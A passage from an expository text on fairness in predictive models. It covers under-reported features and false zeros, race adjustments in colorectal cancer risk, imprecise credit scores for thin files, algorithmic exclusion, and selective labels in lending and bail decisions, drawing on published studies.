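A developer who suspects that a feature is under-reported could remove it. In the census data, women worked 35.4 hours a week on average and men 40.1. A model without working hours could not account for this difference, so it selected too many women and too few men. In the birth data, removing the mental health and addiction features made the model select fewer Medicaid families. But it also made the model select significantly more Black families when it selected fewer than about 7 percent of families overall. Allegheny County removed most of its records of this kind in Version 2. These results suggest that such a change can help one disadvantaged group while exposing another, overlapping group to more scrutiny.

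Another option is to delete every record with a zero, whether the zero is true or false. This is useless for a yes-or-no feature. In the example of the agency, only the 300 people with a recorded history would remain, so the model could not learn how they differ from anyone else. For a count such as prior offences, deletion recovered the true coefficients in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, because the artificial outcomes were exactly linear. But the model still received false zeros when it scored new defendants. Unlike a model trained on the flawed data, it did not partly compensate for them by relying more on correlated features, so the difference between groups grew and accuracy fell.

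Multiple imputation also failed. The researchers could not separate false zeros from true ones, so they replaced them all using patterns learned from defendants with at least one prior offence. This assigned prior offences to many people who had none. The group with the false zeros went from under-selected to over-selected.

### Correcting for a known share of missing values

Akpinar and colleagues propose a remedy that corrects training and prediction separately. It requires an estimate of q, the share of true values that reached the records. Let L₁ be the model's loss on a person when it uses her true value, and L₀ its loss when it uses a zero. The developer wants to minimize L₁, but cannot calculate it for people with false zeros. The augmented loss is

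(loss on the record as it stands) / q − L₀ × (1 − q) / q.

Suppose that q is 0.5, L₁ is 4 and L₀ is 10. If the true value reached the record, the augmented loss is 8 − 10, or −2. If it did not, the augmented loss is 20 − 10, or 10. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 4, which is the loss on the true value. A model trained this way on enough data approaches the one that complete records would have produced. The augmented loss can be negative for some people, so when the researchers use squared error, they add a constraint that prevents this.

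At decision time, the method replaces each zero with the average true value among people in the same group whose record shows zero. In the earlier example, 100 of the 900 privately insured people without a recorded history had been treated, so each of the 900 gets a value of 0.11. Their predicted risk is then 10 + 0.11 × 20, or 12.2 percent, which is correct on average. Publicly insured people with a recorded zero keep it, and their predicted risk remains 10 percent.

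Even with the correction, the agency cannot identify the 100 people whose histories are missing. If it flags everyone with a predicted risk above 20 percent, it still selects 20 percent of the publicly insured and 10 percent of the privately insured. In a model with more features, the correction moves some privately insured people above the cutoff, but which people it moves depends on their other risk factors.

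On the COMPAS data, the method considerably reduced the difference in selection caused by false zeros in prior offences, with about the same accuracy as without it. This was a favourable test, because the outcomes were linear and the researchers had created the false zeros at random within each group, as the method assumes. They leave its use on real administrative data to future work. In practice, records may not be lost at random. For example, a privately insured person with a severe illness may have spent time on Medicaid, which would make her history more likely to appear in public records than that of someone with a mild illness. Separate corrections, like separate missingness indicators, require knowing each person's group at decision time.

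q is also hard to find. An agency could estimate it from private insurers' claims if it could get them. Otherwise, the researchers train a second model to predict, from the other features and the outcome, whether a person's record is above zero, then average its predictions over the people whose record is above zero. This gives the right answer only if the other data show almost exactly who has a true value above zero. In the example, the only other information is who had a crisis, so the method would estimate that 12 percent of privately insured people's histories reached the files, when the true share is 50 percent.

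### Family history of cancer

A model that includes group membership can learn that a zero means different things in different groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* with family history of colorectal cancer, which doctors use to decide whom to screen. They cite earlier studies showing that White patients' family histories are better known and documented. A "no" in a Black patient's record may therefore be less reliable, because the doctor may not have asked or the patient may not have known.

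The researchers used a survey of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, most of whom had joined through community health centres in the southeastern United States. Their main analysis treated "don't know" as no family history, which made missing information look like a real "no". In the table, the odds ratio compares the odds of cancer for people who reported a family history with the odds for those who did not, after adjusting for age.

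| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 53,805 | 24,031 |
| Reported a family history | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Answered "don't know" | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within 10 years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds ratio for family history (95% interval) | 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29) | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.38) |

Family history predicted cancer among White participants but not among Black participants. A model without race used the same odds ratio for family history, 1.26, for everyone. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the weight of family history depend on it, the predictions matched actual risk better in both groups. The AUC rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants.

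The effect on who would count as high-risk was larger. Black participants made up 66.1 percent of the half with the highest predicted risk under the model without race, and 74.4 percent under the model with race. Given the make-up of the sample, the percentage of Black participants who were in the high-risk half therefore rose from about 48 to 54, while the percentage of White participants who were in it fell from about 55 to 41.

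It is less certain how much of this comes from under-reporting. The researchers obtained similar results when they added income, education and insurance to the model, and when they coded "don't know" differently. They conclude that under-reporting is an important contributor, though other effects may also contribute. But under-reporting of a rare yes-or-no feature should hardly change its odds ratio. Suppose 10 percent of Black participants truly had a family history, so that about 4 percent of those recorded without one were misclassified. If family history mattered as much for Black participants as for White participants, this misclassification would reduce the odds ratio only from 1.74 to about 1.69. The ratio would fall to 1.29, the top of the interval for Black participants, only if nearly half of those recorded without a family history actually had one.

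Most of the difference must therefore have another cause, such as relatives' other cancers being wrongly reported as colorectal, or a weaker true link between family history and cancer in this group. The larger share of Black participants in the high-risk half probably comes mostly from another part of the model. Among people with no reported family history, the odds of cancer were 1.38 times as high for Black participants as for White participants. Zink and colleagues attribute this to several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment. Race may improve these predictions mainly by acting as a proxy for those causes, and only slightly by correcting the family histories.

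### Objections to using race

Critics of race adjustments point to cases where the adjustments delayed care. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a formula that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16 percent, on the theory that Black Americans have more muscle. This made their kidneys appear healthier than they were and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* summarizes two further concerns, that models that adjust for race judge individuals by their group's average and that they encourage doctors to regard race as a biological category. It also describes the opposing concern that leaving race out can make predictions less accurate, especially for minority patients.

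*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that by May 2026 medical societies had removed race from standard formulas for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two other societies kept it in calculators for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fractures, because removing it would have caused a disproportionate loss of accuracy that they considered unfair to underserved patients.

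Zink and colleagues estimated their adjustment from patients' outcomes, whereas the kidney formula relied on a conjecture about muscle. They also warn that a race adjustment can fail if the model is trained on biased outcomes. Even a well-estimated adjustment can be wrong for an individual. In their model, a reported family history raises a Black patient's predicted odds of cancer by only 2 percent, even if she knows that her mother had the disease. If clinics began to record Black patients' family histories more reliably, the model would still give those histories little weight until someone retrained it.

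## People with sparse records or none

Someone whose only account is a credit card opened last year has a thin file, a record that may be accurate but has too little history to support a precise prediction. A lender that interprets the file correctly will expect this person to be a fairly average borrower, because it has little evidence of anything else. That expectation may be right on average for people with thin files, but it is wrong about many individuals. Some systems produce no prediction for people with no record.

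### How imprecision affects good applicants

Suppose two groups of loan applicants are equally creditworthy. In each group, true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the lender wants to approve everyone whose quality is above 0.5. The lender sees only a signal s, which is true quality plus random noise. The noise averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation σ is 0.5 in group A, whose members have long credit histories, and 1.1 in group B, whose members have little credit history.

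A high signal is probably due partly to luck, so the best estimate of an applicant's quality lies between the signal and the group average of 0:

expected quality = s / (1 + σ²).

An applicant with a signal of 1 has an expected quality of 0.80 in group A and 0.45 in group B. If the lender approves applicants whose expected quality exceeds 0.5, it approves the applicant from group A and refuses the one from group B.

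The errors in these estimates average zero in both groups. The estimates are also calibrated, meaning that applicants with an expected quality of 0.6 have an average quality of 0.6. But the estimates for group B are clustered closer to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.67 compared with 0.89 for group A, so fewer of them reach the cutoff.

| | Group A (noise 0.5) | Group B (noise 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
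| Applicants with true quality above 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Applicants the lender approves | 28.8% | 22.9% |
| Share refused among those above 0.5 | 24.2% | 49.4% |
| Share approved among those below 0.5 | 7.8% | 10.5% |

The lender refuses about half the good applicants in group B and a quarter of those in group A. An applicant with a true quality of 1, which is better than 84 percent of people, has a 77 percent chance of approval in group A and a 46 percent chance in group B. But noise helps some weaker applicants. Someone of exactly average quality has an 11 percent chance of approval in group A and a 16 percent chance in group B.

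With a cutoff of −0.5, the lender approves 71.2 percent of group A and 77.1 percent of group B. Most applicants now pass unless there is strong evidence against them, and thin files rarely contain strong evidence. Thin files therefore lower a group's approval rate when loans are hard to get and raise it when loans are easy to get.

Group B's approval rate is lower only because the lender allows for the noise. If the lender approved everyone with a signal above 0.625, the level that group A needs, it would approve 33.7 percent of group B. Even then, an applicant with a quality of 1 would have a 63 percent chance of approval in group B, compared with 77 percent in group A. A scoring model can allow for the noise without knowing anyone's group, because it will give short histories less weight if they predicted repayment poorly among past borrowers.

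### Statistical discrimination

Economists call unequal treatment statistical discrimination when it results from predicting individuals' qualities with limited information, without any hostility towards a group. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Edmund Phelps, 1972) describes an employer who judges job applicants by a test score and their group. The employer might believe that one group is less productive on average, or might find the test less reliable for one group. Thin files are an example of the second problem.

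Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, pointed out that an unreliable test does not by itself lower a group's average pay. If employers pay each worker their expected productivity, two equally productive groups earn the same on average. Able workers in the group with the less reliable test earn less than equally able workers in the other group, and less able workers earn more. Average pay would differ if employers also disliked risk.

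Unlike a wage, a loan decision has only two outcomes, approval or refusal. In the example above, the lender is indifferent to risk and expected quality averages 0 in both groups, yet the approval rates differ by 6 percentage points. A lender that disliked risk would refuse even more of group B, because its estimates of their quality are less certain.

### Credit scores of American mortgage applicants

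*How Costly is Noise?* is the most detailed test of this theory in lending. Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million American consumers to property records and marketing data. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as those in the lowest quarter of estimated income. They examined how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default by mortgage applicants.

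The score's AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others, a difference of 7 percent. It was 0.787 for low-income applicants and 0.868 for those with higher incomes, a difference of 9 percent. Measured by its improvement over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, the score was about 16 percent less informative for minority applicants and 22 percent less informative for low-income ones.

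Blattner and Nelson also estimated the noise directly, using a model of how lenders make decisions. The noise had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, the same ratio as between groups B and A in the example.

### Estimating the risk of refused applicants

Refused applicants have no label, but leaving them out would have hidden part of the problem, because differences in AUC tended to be smaller among approved applicants. Blattner and Nelson estimated the risk of refused applicants in two ways.

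The first method was to look at refused applicants' other debts. The researchers counted a person as defaulting if, within two years of applying, they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, a car loan or a line of credit secured on their home. Among approved applicants, this measure predicted default on the mortgage. More than 90 percent of all applicants had at least one loan on file, so the method covered nearly everyone who was refused, but it cannot measure the risk of people who have never borrowed. The researchers also had to infer refusals. They counted someone as refused if a mortgage lender checked their credit and no new mortgage appeared in the next nine months, though some of these people may have changed their minds.

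The second method used the timing of bank examinations. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, US regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in low- and moderate-income areas, and banks tend to lend more in those areas just before an examination. The extra loans go to people the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. If a bank makes 10 extra loans and has 3 extra defaults, the default rate among these marginal borrowers is 30 percent.

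Comparing marginal borrowers with average ones then indicates how much lenders know. If lenders had almost no information, they would be choosing nearly at random, and marginal borrowers would default about as often as average ones. The more lenders know, the wider the difference should be. In the data, marginal borrowers' default rates were 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the average for their group. To estimate how noisy the scores were, Blattner and Nelson combined this comparison with approval rates and the strength of the link between scores and defaults. The estimates for low-income applicants are less certain because the inspections had a weaker effect on lending to them.

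Marginal borrowers defaulted at similar rates, 6.9 percent for minority borrowers and 6.3 percent for others. If lenders had held minority applicants to a higher standard out of prejudice, marginal minority borrowers should have defaulted less often than the others. The noise can therefore produce unequal results even when lenders apply about the same standard to everyone.

### Why the scores are less accurate for some groups

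One possible explanation for the difference in accuracy is that a single scoring formula fits the majority better than smaller groups. US law forbids lenders to use race in credit scores, so a model cannot openly apply different formulas to different groups. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training their own models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Training a separate model for each group hardly changed the difference in accuracy, and giving the smaller group more weight in training did not help. The same facts predicted default in much the same way in every group.

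The contents of the files mattered more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before or had never had a mortgage, and both were more common among minority and low-income applicants.

To measure the combined effect, the researchers sorted applicants into nine types of file by length of history, past defaults and whether they had a mortgage. Differences between groups in how common each type was accounted for 46 to 53 percent of the gap in AUC. That share includes the effects of past defaults and of the kinds of loan people hold, although it is often described as the effect of thin files. Missing history alone probably explains less than half of the gap.

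The rest of the difference was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which the main credit bureaus usually lack, did not reduce this remaining difference. Blattner and Nelson suggest that it may reflect less stable incomes, which make a first default harder to predict however much a lender knows about the past. But they tested only one additional source of data, and others, such as bank transactions, might be more informative.

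*Credit Scores* (2024) found more benefit from better models. Albanesi and Vamossy compared a widely used credit score with their own machine-learning model, which was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it coped better with poor data. It also ranked these groups as more creditworthy than the standard score did. The two studies measured different things, since a new model can improve predictions for disadvantaged groups without making them as accurate as those for everyone else. But their results still conflict on how much lenders could gain by changing only the model, because Blattner and Nelson's machine-learning models were only about as accurate as the commercial score.

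### What equal precision would change

Blattner and Nelson used their model of lending to simulate a market in which credit scores were as precise for disadvantaged applicants as for others. They kept everyone's true risk the same and let lenders adjust their cutoffs to break even. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which removed about half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of this increase came from lenders no longer refusing people whose true risk was acceptable.

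For low-income applicants, the approval rate rose by only 0.8 points. Their initial approval rate was about 35 percent, compared with more than 50 percent for higher-income applicants, so the increase closed at most about a twentieth of the gap. More precise scores helped creditworthy low-income applicants but also identified risky ones whom lenders had been approving by mistake. The claim in the paper's abstract that equal precision could cut disparities in approval rates by about half for disadvantaged groups therefore applies much better to minority applicants than to low-income ones.

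In another simulation, the difference between groups in wrongful refusals grew when lenders had to rely on credit scores alone, without information such as the size of the loan compared with the value of the house. Extra information about an applicant helps more when her score is imprecise, so a lender that automates its decisions by using only the score may harm people with sparse credit records.

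These results depend on the model's assumptions that true risk and noise are normally distributed and that competition between lenders is perfect. The model also ignores interest rates, although real lenders can charge more instead of refusing applicants whose risk is uncertain. It also assumes that lenders know how precise the scores are for each group. A real lender may not use race, but it can see how long each applicant's credit history is. It would then have less reason to discount the score of a minority applicant with a long history, and the harm would fall mainly on people with thin files, whatever their race.

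The simulations also leave out what happens over time. People who are refused credit have fewer chances to build the records they need to qualify later. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis" and warn that better scoring formulas may not be enough to end it.

### Newer evidence on race and credit files

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller differences in the amount of data. It matched the credit records of more than 25 million people to census and tax data, so it could use self-reported race instead of guessing race from names. By age 30, Black Americans had an average of 10 accounts on file and White Americans had 11, but their average credit scores differed by 97 points.

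Late payments accounted for most of that difference. By age 30, 73 percent of Black Americans and 36 percent of White Americans had fallen at least 90 days behind on a bill or debt in the previous four years, most often on phone, television and energy bills. When the researchers reweighted the data to give both groups similar first accounts, the gap in scores barely narrowed. Giving them similar records of late payment removed another 65 percent of the gap.

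These findings and the ones from mortgage applicants can both be true. Two groups can have a similar average number of accounts even if one has twice as many people with only one or two accounts. Mortgage applicants are also not typical of all adults. Bakker and colleagues mainly explained why average scores differ, while Blattner and Nelson studied how far each person's risk differs from what their score predicts. A group can have a higher average risk and still include many reliable borrowers whom an imprecise score fails to identify.

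The newer study is evidence that better predictions would not necessarily raise a disadvantaged group's scores. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black borrowers fell seriously behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 47 percent of White borrowers. The score therefore underestimated the average risk of Black borrowers relative to White borrowers. Bakker and colleagues calculate that if scores included the predictive information in race, the average gap between the two groups would grow from about 100 to 130 points.

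Among people with the same credit score, those from a riskier group can default more often even if the score has no systematic error. When a score is imprecise, people who share it tend to have true risks closer to their own group's average. In their 2021 paper, Blattner and Nelson reproduced this pattern in simulations and reported a similar one among mortgage applicants. Bakker and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 version of that paper as finding no such difference. More precise information would help reliable borrowers in a high-risk group stand out, but it could also lower the group's average score.

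### How many people have no score

Comparisons of credit score accuracy leave out people without a score. The table compares the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's first estimate of their share of all US adults with the correction that Kambara and Luce published in June 2025.

| | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| A record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
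| A score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The agency estimates the number of people without a credit record by subtracting the number of credit records from the number of adults in census data. Its first sample lacked some kinds of files, so the subtraction counted people with those files as having no record. The agency also made a smaller error in the opposite direction by counting files that contained only inquiries from lenders, which show no history of borrowing. Correcting this error alone would have raised the first estimate to 12.0 percent.

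Most of the people affected by the correction had a file but no score, so the total share of adults without a score in 2010 changed little, from 19.3 to 18.5 percent. An unscored file may be no better than no file for someone applying to a lender that requires a score.

The corrected figures may still be too low. Bakker and colleagues point out that some credit files belong to people who are not in the census data, for example because they have moved abroad. When one total is subtracted from the other, these files offset residents who have none. The researchers matched individuals instead and found that 9 percent had no file at age 30 and 8 percent at 35. But their sample included only people with a Social Security number who appeared in the 2000 or 2010 census, so it missed many recent immigrants, who usually arrive without any US credit history.

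The agency's update doesn't break down its results by race or any other group, and leaves that to future work. Its earlier reports compared groups, but the 2015 comparisons used the incomplete sample, so they were distorted too if the missing files belonged more often to one group than another. In Bakker and colleagues' data, 94 percent of Black Americans had a file by age 30, compared with 91 percent of all Americans. This is evidence against a large racial gap in having any file at all, at least among the people their sample covered.

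Whether someone with a thin file gets a score also depends on the scoring company. According to Bakker and colleagues, FICO, VantageScore's main rival, requires an account that has been open for at least six months and activity reported in the last six months. VantageScore 4.0 has neither requirement, and its makers claim that it covers 94 percent of US adults, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* But scoring a thin file adds no information to it, so the person gets an imprecise score, which may still fall below a lender's cutoff.

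### Algorithmic exclusion

The economist Catherine Tucker introduced the term "algorithmic exclusion" in *Algorithmic exclusion* (2023) for cases in which an algorithm cannot make a prediction about someone because their data are missing or too low in quality. Tucker argues that the conditions that make people poor or marginalized also leave them with less data. People with little money or insecure work deal less with banks, formal employers and online services, so they leave fewer of the records that algorithms use.

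Even a well-trained credit model cannot score an applicant about whom it has no data. Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, compares this to a satellite navigation system in a tunnel, which cannot give directions without the car's position, even with a perfect map and well-designed software.

An audit that examines only the predictions a system makes can miss such failures. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the lender approves 70 percent of applicants with a score in both groups. If it refuses everyone without a score, and 5 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second have none, it approves 665 people from the first group and 560 from the second. An auditor who compares only scored applicants will find no difference. The gap also depends on how the lender handles applicants without a score. If its staff reviewed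 those applications by hand and approved 70 percent of them in each group, the groups would have equal approval rates.

Imputation helps little here because, as Tucker notes, the dataset has no row for the person. The lender could assume that she is average. In the earlier example, where quality averages 0, a lender that did this with a cutoff of 0.5 would refuse everyone without a record, although 31 percent of them are good enough. At a cutoff of −0.5, it would approve everyone without a record. Tucker reports that many systems, including some at companies linked to credit bureaus, return no prediction.

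Tucker's definition is not entirely consistent. The 2025 paper defines algorithmic exclusion as any "failure or harm arising from insufficient input data", which would include imprecise scores as well as missing ones. One of its examples is the US government's system for distributing early COVID-19 vaccines, which used survey data that may have undercounted Black Americans and renters. That system still produced an allocation, so the example is closer to under-reporting than to a missing prediction. The distinction matters to auditors, who can find missing predictions by counting unscored people but must compare scores with outcomes to find imprecise ones.

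Tucker proposes that laws on algorithmic bias should treat exclusion as an equally important harm, and argues that exclusion should be relatively easy to monitor because software can detect when a required input is missing. That works when the field is blank, but not when missing information is stored as zero. A rule that penalized missing predictions could also encourage companies to produce poor ones. Tucker replies that auditors can at least examine a poor prediction and find out what went wrong.

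Being excluded can also protect people. Tucker limits the proposal to systems whose predictions benefit the people they describe, and cites immigration enforcement as a use where predictions can harm them. The proposal also exempts people who deliberately avoid leaving data, such as those who choose not to use credit cards or smartphones. A lender may find that exemption hard to apply, because it can rarely tell from an empty file whether someone avoided credit or could not get it.

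## Outcomes seen only for people who were approved or investigated

Selective labels are outcomes observed only for people whom an earlier decision selected, such as repayment by applicants who got a loan. Judges create selective labels when they decide on bail, because a defendant held in jail until trial cannot miss a court date. Doctors create them when they order tests, because a patient who isn't tested has no result. Lenders and judges select people who seem safe, so the people with labels are usually better risks than the rest, whereas patients with labels are usually sicker because doctors test people who seem ill. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites credit research in which testing a model on approved applicants systematically misstated its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

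### What a model learns from 200 approved applicants

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical records and 800 of them would repay. Loan officers interview them all and approve 200, relying on signs that nobody enters in the database, such as how well an applicant explains her plans. Of these 200 borrowers, 190 (95 percent) repay. A model trained on the approved loans uses only the recorded facts, so it predicts a 5 percent risk of default for all 1,000 applicants. The true risk is 20 percent overall and about 24 percent among the 800 whom the officers refused. If the lender replaces its officers with the model and approves everyone with this record, it will expect 50 defaults and get 200.

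Which group the error favours depends on how the officers chose. The table shows two possibilities for groups A and B, each with 1,000 such applicants and a true default risk of 20 percent.

| How the officers chose | Group | Approved | Repaid | Default risk the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They could read the signs only in group A | A | 200 | 190 | 5% |
| | B | 200 | 160 | 20% |
| They read the signs in both groups but were stricter with B | A | 600 | 528 | 12% |
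| | B | 200 | 190 | 5% |

In the first case, the officers choose almost blindly in group B, and a model that can tell the groups apart rates B as four times as risky as A. In the second, the officers lend only to the most reliable applicants from group B, so the model rates B as safer. The officers' prejudice against B helps B once the model takes over. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) showed that this reversal occurs under quite general conditions when outcomes are known only for people a prejudiced decision maker selected.

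### Which quantities the records can supply

Goel and colleagues used causal graphs to work out what a developer can learn from such data. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. An arrow from income to the loan decision, for example, means that income affects who appears in the data. The researchers assumed that the data contain nothing about refused applicants, not even their features, and that the decision does not change whether a person would repay. They call a distribution recoverable if some method of estimating it approaches the true distribution as the amount of data grows.

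| How past decisions were made | Chance of repayment, given features and group | Mix of features and groups among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, from recorded features | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| By people using unrecorded facts that affect repayment only through recorded features | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| By people using unrecorded facts that affect repayment directly | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
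| In two stages, each using recorded features | Recoverable | Not recoverable |

When software decides from recorded features, the labels are missing at random (MAR), so the approved loans show the right repayment rate for each kind of applicant. In the example with loan officers, the labels are missing not at random (MNAR), because the signs the officers noticed also predict repayment. Giving the officers an algorithm's advice does not change either result.

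The positive results hold only if the lender approved some applicants of every kind. If software refused everyone with a credit score below 600, the lender has no repayment records for them, and any prediction about them extrapolates from people with higher scores. Leaving out the group attribute can also cause errors. If members of one group are less likely to repay than others with the same features, perhaps because employers discriminate against them, the observed repayment rate for each set of features depends on the mix of groups the lender approved.

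The last column of the table shows why many fairness methods fail on this kind of data. Equalized odds depends on the share of would-be repayers whom a model refuses. To calculate that share, a lender needs to know how many repayers of each kind apply, which even a model that gives every individual the correct probability does not provide. Goel and colleagues proved that error rates estimated naively from the approved loans stay wrong no matter how many loans there are. The same is true of selection rates.

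They tested this by deleting from the Adult and COMPAS training data the people whom a simple model considered least likely to have the favourable outcome. The test data stayed complete. When trained on the complete Adult data, a fairness algorithm that reweights the training records left a difference of 7.1 percentage points between groups' selection rates. When it was trained on the reduced data, the difference was 24.1 points. In COMPAS the difference grew from 11.9 to 23.4 points. A second algorithm, designed to equalize false negative rates, left a difference of 0.6 points in the reduced COMPAS training data but 9.9 points in the test data, though part of that increase may be the usual decline in performance on new data.

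Some fairness requirements need only the quantities that can be recovered from the data, provided the decision maker applies them to current applicants. Suppose an employer is considering ten people from one group with a 90 percent chance of doing the job well and ten with a 50 percent chance. The employer can expect 14 of the 20 to do well, including 9 of the first ten. Hiring the first ten would therefore select 64 percent of the good workers, which the employer can compare with the same figure for another group. Goel and colleagues built a method of this kind for hiring and other multi-stage processes, where each stage picks its best candidates subject to a fairness requirement. On three datasets, it selected candidates about as accurately as a method that knew the full mix of features in advance. It still depends on correct probabilities, which the employer will not have if past recruiters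 relied on unrecorded impressions.

### Models that are fair only on the selected sample

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied what happens when a developer adjusts a model to be fair on the selected people and then applies it to everyone. They call the unfairness that remains in the whole population residual unfairness. They proved that it can harm the same group that past decisions harmed, even when the model's risk predictions are correct.

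Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 applicants who would repay, spread evenly over five credit grades. In the past, a lender approved all of these applicants in group A, but in group B it approved only those in the top two grades and half of those in the third. The lender now wants a model that approves 80 percent of repayers in each group, and it sets the cutoffs using data on the people it approved before.

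| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved in the past | 1,000 | 500 |
| Grades the adjusted model approves | Top four | Top two |
| Share of past borrowers who repaid whom it approves | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all repayers whom it approves | 80% | 40% |

The adjustment itself causes the harm. If the lender approved the top four grades in both groups, it would approve 80 percent of all repayers in each. But it would also approve all of group B's past borrowers, so a developer who checked only the records would think the lender favoured B and would raise B's cutoff. Past strictness towards B therefore hurts B here, although it helped B in the example with loan officers. In that example, unrecorded signs made the model's predictions too favourable to B. Here the predictions are right, but the adjustment gives B the wrong cutoff.

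Kallus and Zhou call the cause of residual unfairness "disparate benefit of the doubt", meaning that past decision makers accepted lower-scoring people from one group than from the other. A sensible lender approves mainly high scorers in every group, so past borrowers usually have higher scores than applicants in general. Residual unfairness can still arise if this gap is larger in one group.

The researchers also studied New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model on past stops to predict who would not be carrying a weapon, and adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it would wrongly target 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. To estimate its effect on the whole city, they weighted the stops so that their mix of races and precincts matched the census. By this estimate, the model would wrongly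 target 11 percent of innocent White people, 14 percent of Black people, 15 percent of Black Hispanic people and 20 percent of White Hispanic people.

These estimates assume that people the police stopped resemble other people of the same race in the same precinct. That is doubtful, because the model's features include the officers' reasons for suspicion, which don't exist for people who weren't stopped. The experiment shows that a model can lose its apparent fairness when the population changes, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

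A lender that keeps refused applications can use similar weights with more confidence if it based its past decisions on recorded facts. In the example, the lender approved half of the group B applicants in the third grade, so each approved borrower would count twice. Weights cannot help with the bottom two grades, where group B has no borrowers.

### Lenient and strict judges

If courts assign cases to judges at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' records show what happens to some of the people a strict judge would have jailed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses these differences in leniency to compare algorithms with human decision-makers, through a method called contraction.

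Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 miss court or commit a crime. The most lenient judge releases 90 of 100. A researcher uses the algorithm to rank those 90 by risk and pretends to jail the 20 riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are all on record. If only 10 of them missed court or committed a crime, the algorithm would have done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison is valid even if both judges relied on facts that the algorithm lacks. But it cannot evaluate a policy that releases more than 90 percent of defendants, and it is unreliable if the most lenient judge heard few cases.

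*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) reports that New York City could in principle have jailed 42 percent fewer people, with no increase in crime, if its courts had used an algorithm's predictions. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would have benefited most. But an algorithm that reduces jailing could still treat Black and white defendants differently when they pose the same risk.

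Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, measured that difference directly. They imagined a "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone and so would have no missing outcomes. No such judge exists, but a researcher can extrapolate from real judges. If judges who release 70, 80 and 90 percent of defendants see misconduct by 26, 29 and 32 percent of those they release, extending the straight line gives an estimate of 35 percent for a judge who releases everyone.

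The researchers applied this to 595,186 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, handled by 268 judges. They defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested again. They estimated that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would commit misconduct if judges released them all. They then trained an algorithm on the released defendants, without giving it their race, and set it to recommend release for 73 percent of defendants, the city's actual release rate. It recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

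Most of that gap was among defendants who would have committed misconduct. The algorithm recommended release for an estimated 65 percent of white defendants in this group and 49 percent of Black defendants. Among defendants who would have behaved well, the racial gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that the algorithm was lenient towards risky white defendants is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was harsh towards safe Black defendants.

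In this case, ignoring the missing outcomes and using only released defendants would have lowered the estimate by just 1.2 points. One possible reason is that New York's judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, so far fewer outcomes were missing than in the loan officer example.

A later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), found that missing outcomes mattered more for accuracy than for discrimination. Risk scores from a standard linear model were 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting the model for missing outcomes cut its mean squared error by about 12.5 percent but hardly changed the racial gap.

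To remove the gap, the researchers adjusted the features. For example, if Black defendants have on average 0.5 more prior convictions than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the researchers subtract 0.5 from each Black defendant's total before training the model. The final model had no racial gap by this measure, and its error was still 12.1 percent below that of the standard model. The adjustment requires the defendant's race, which courts may not be allowed to use.

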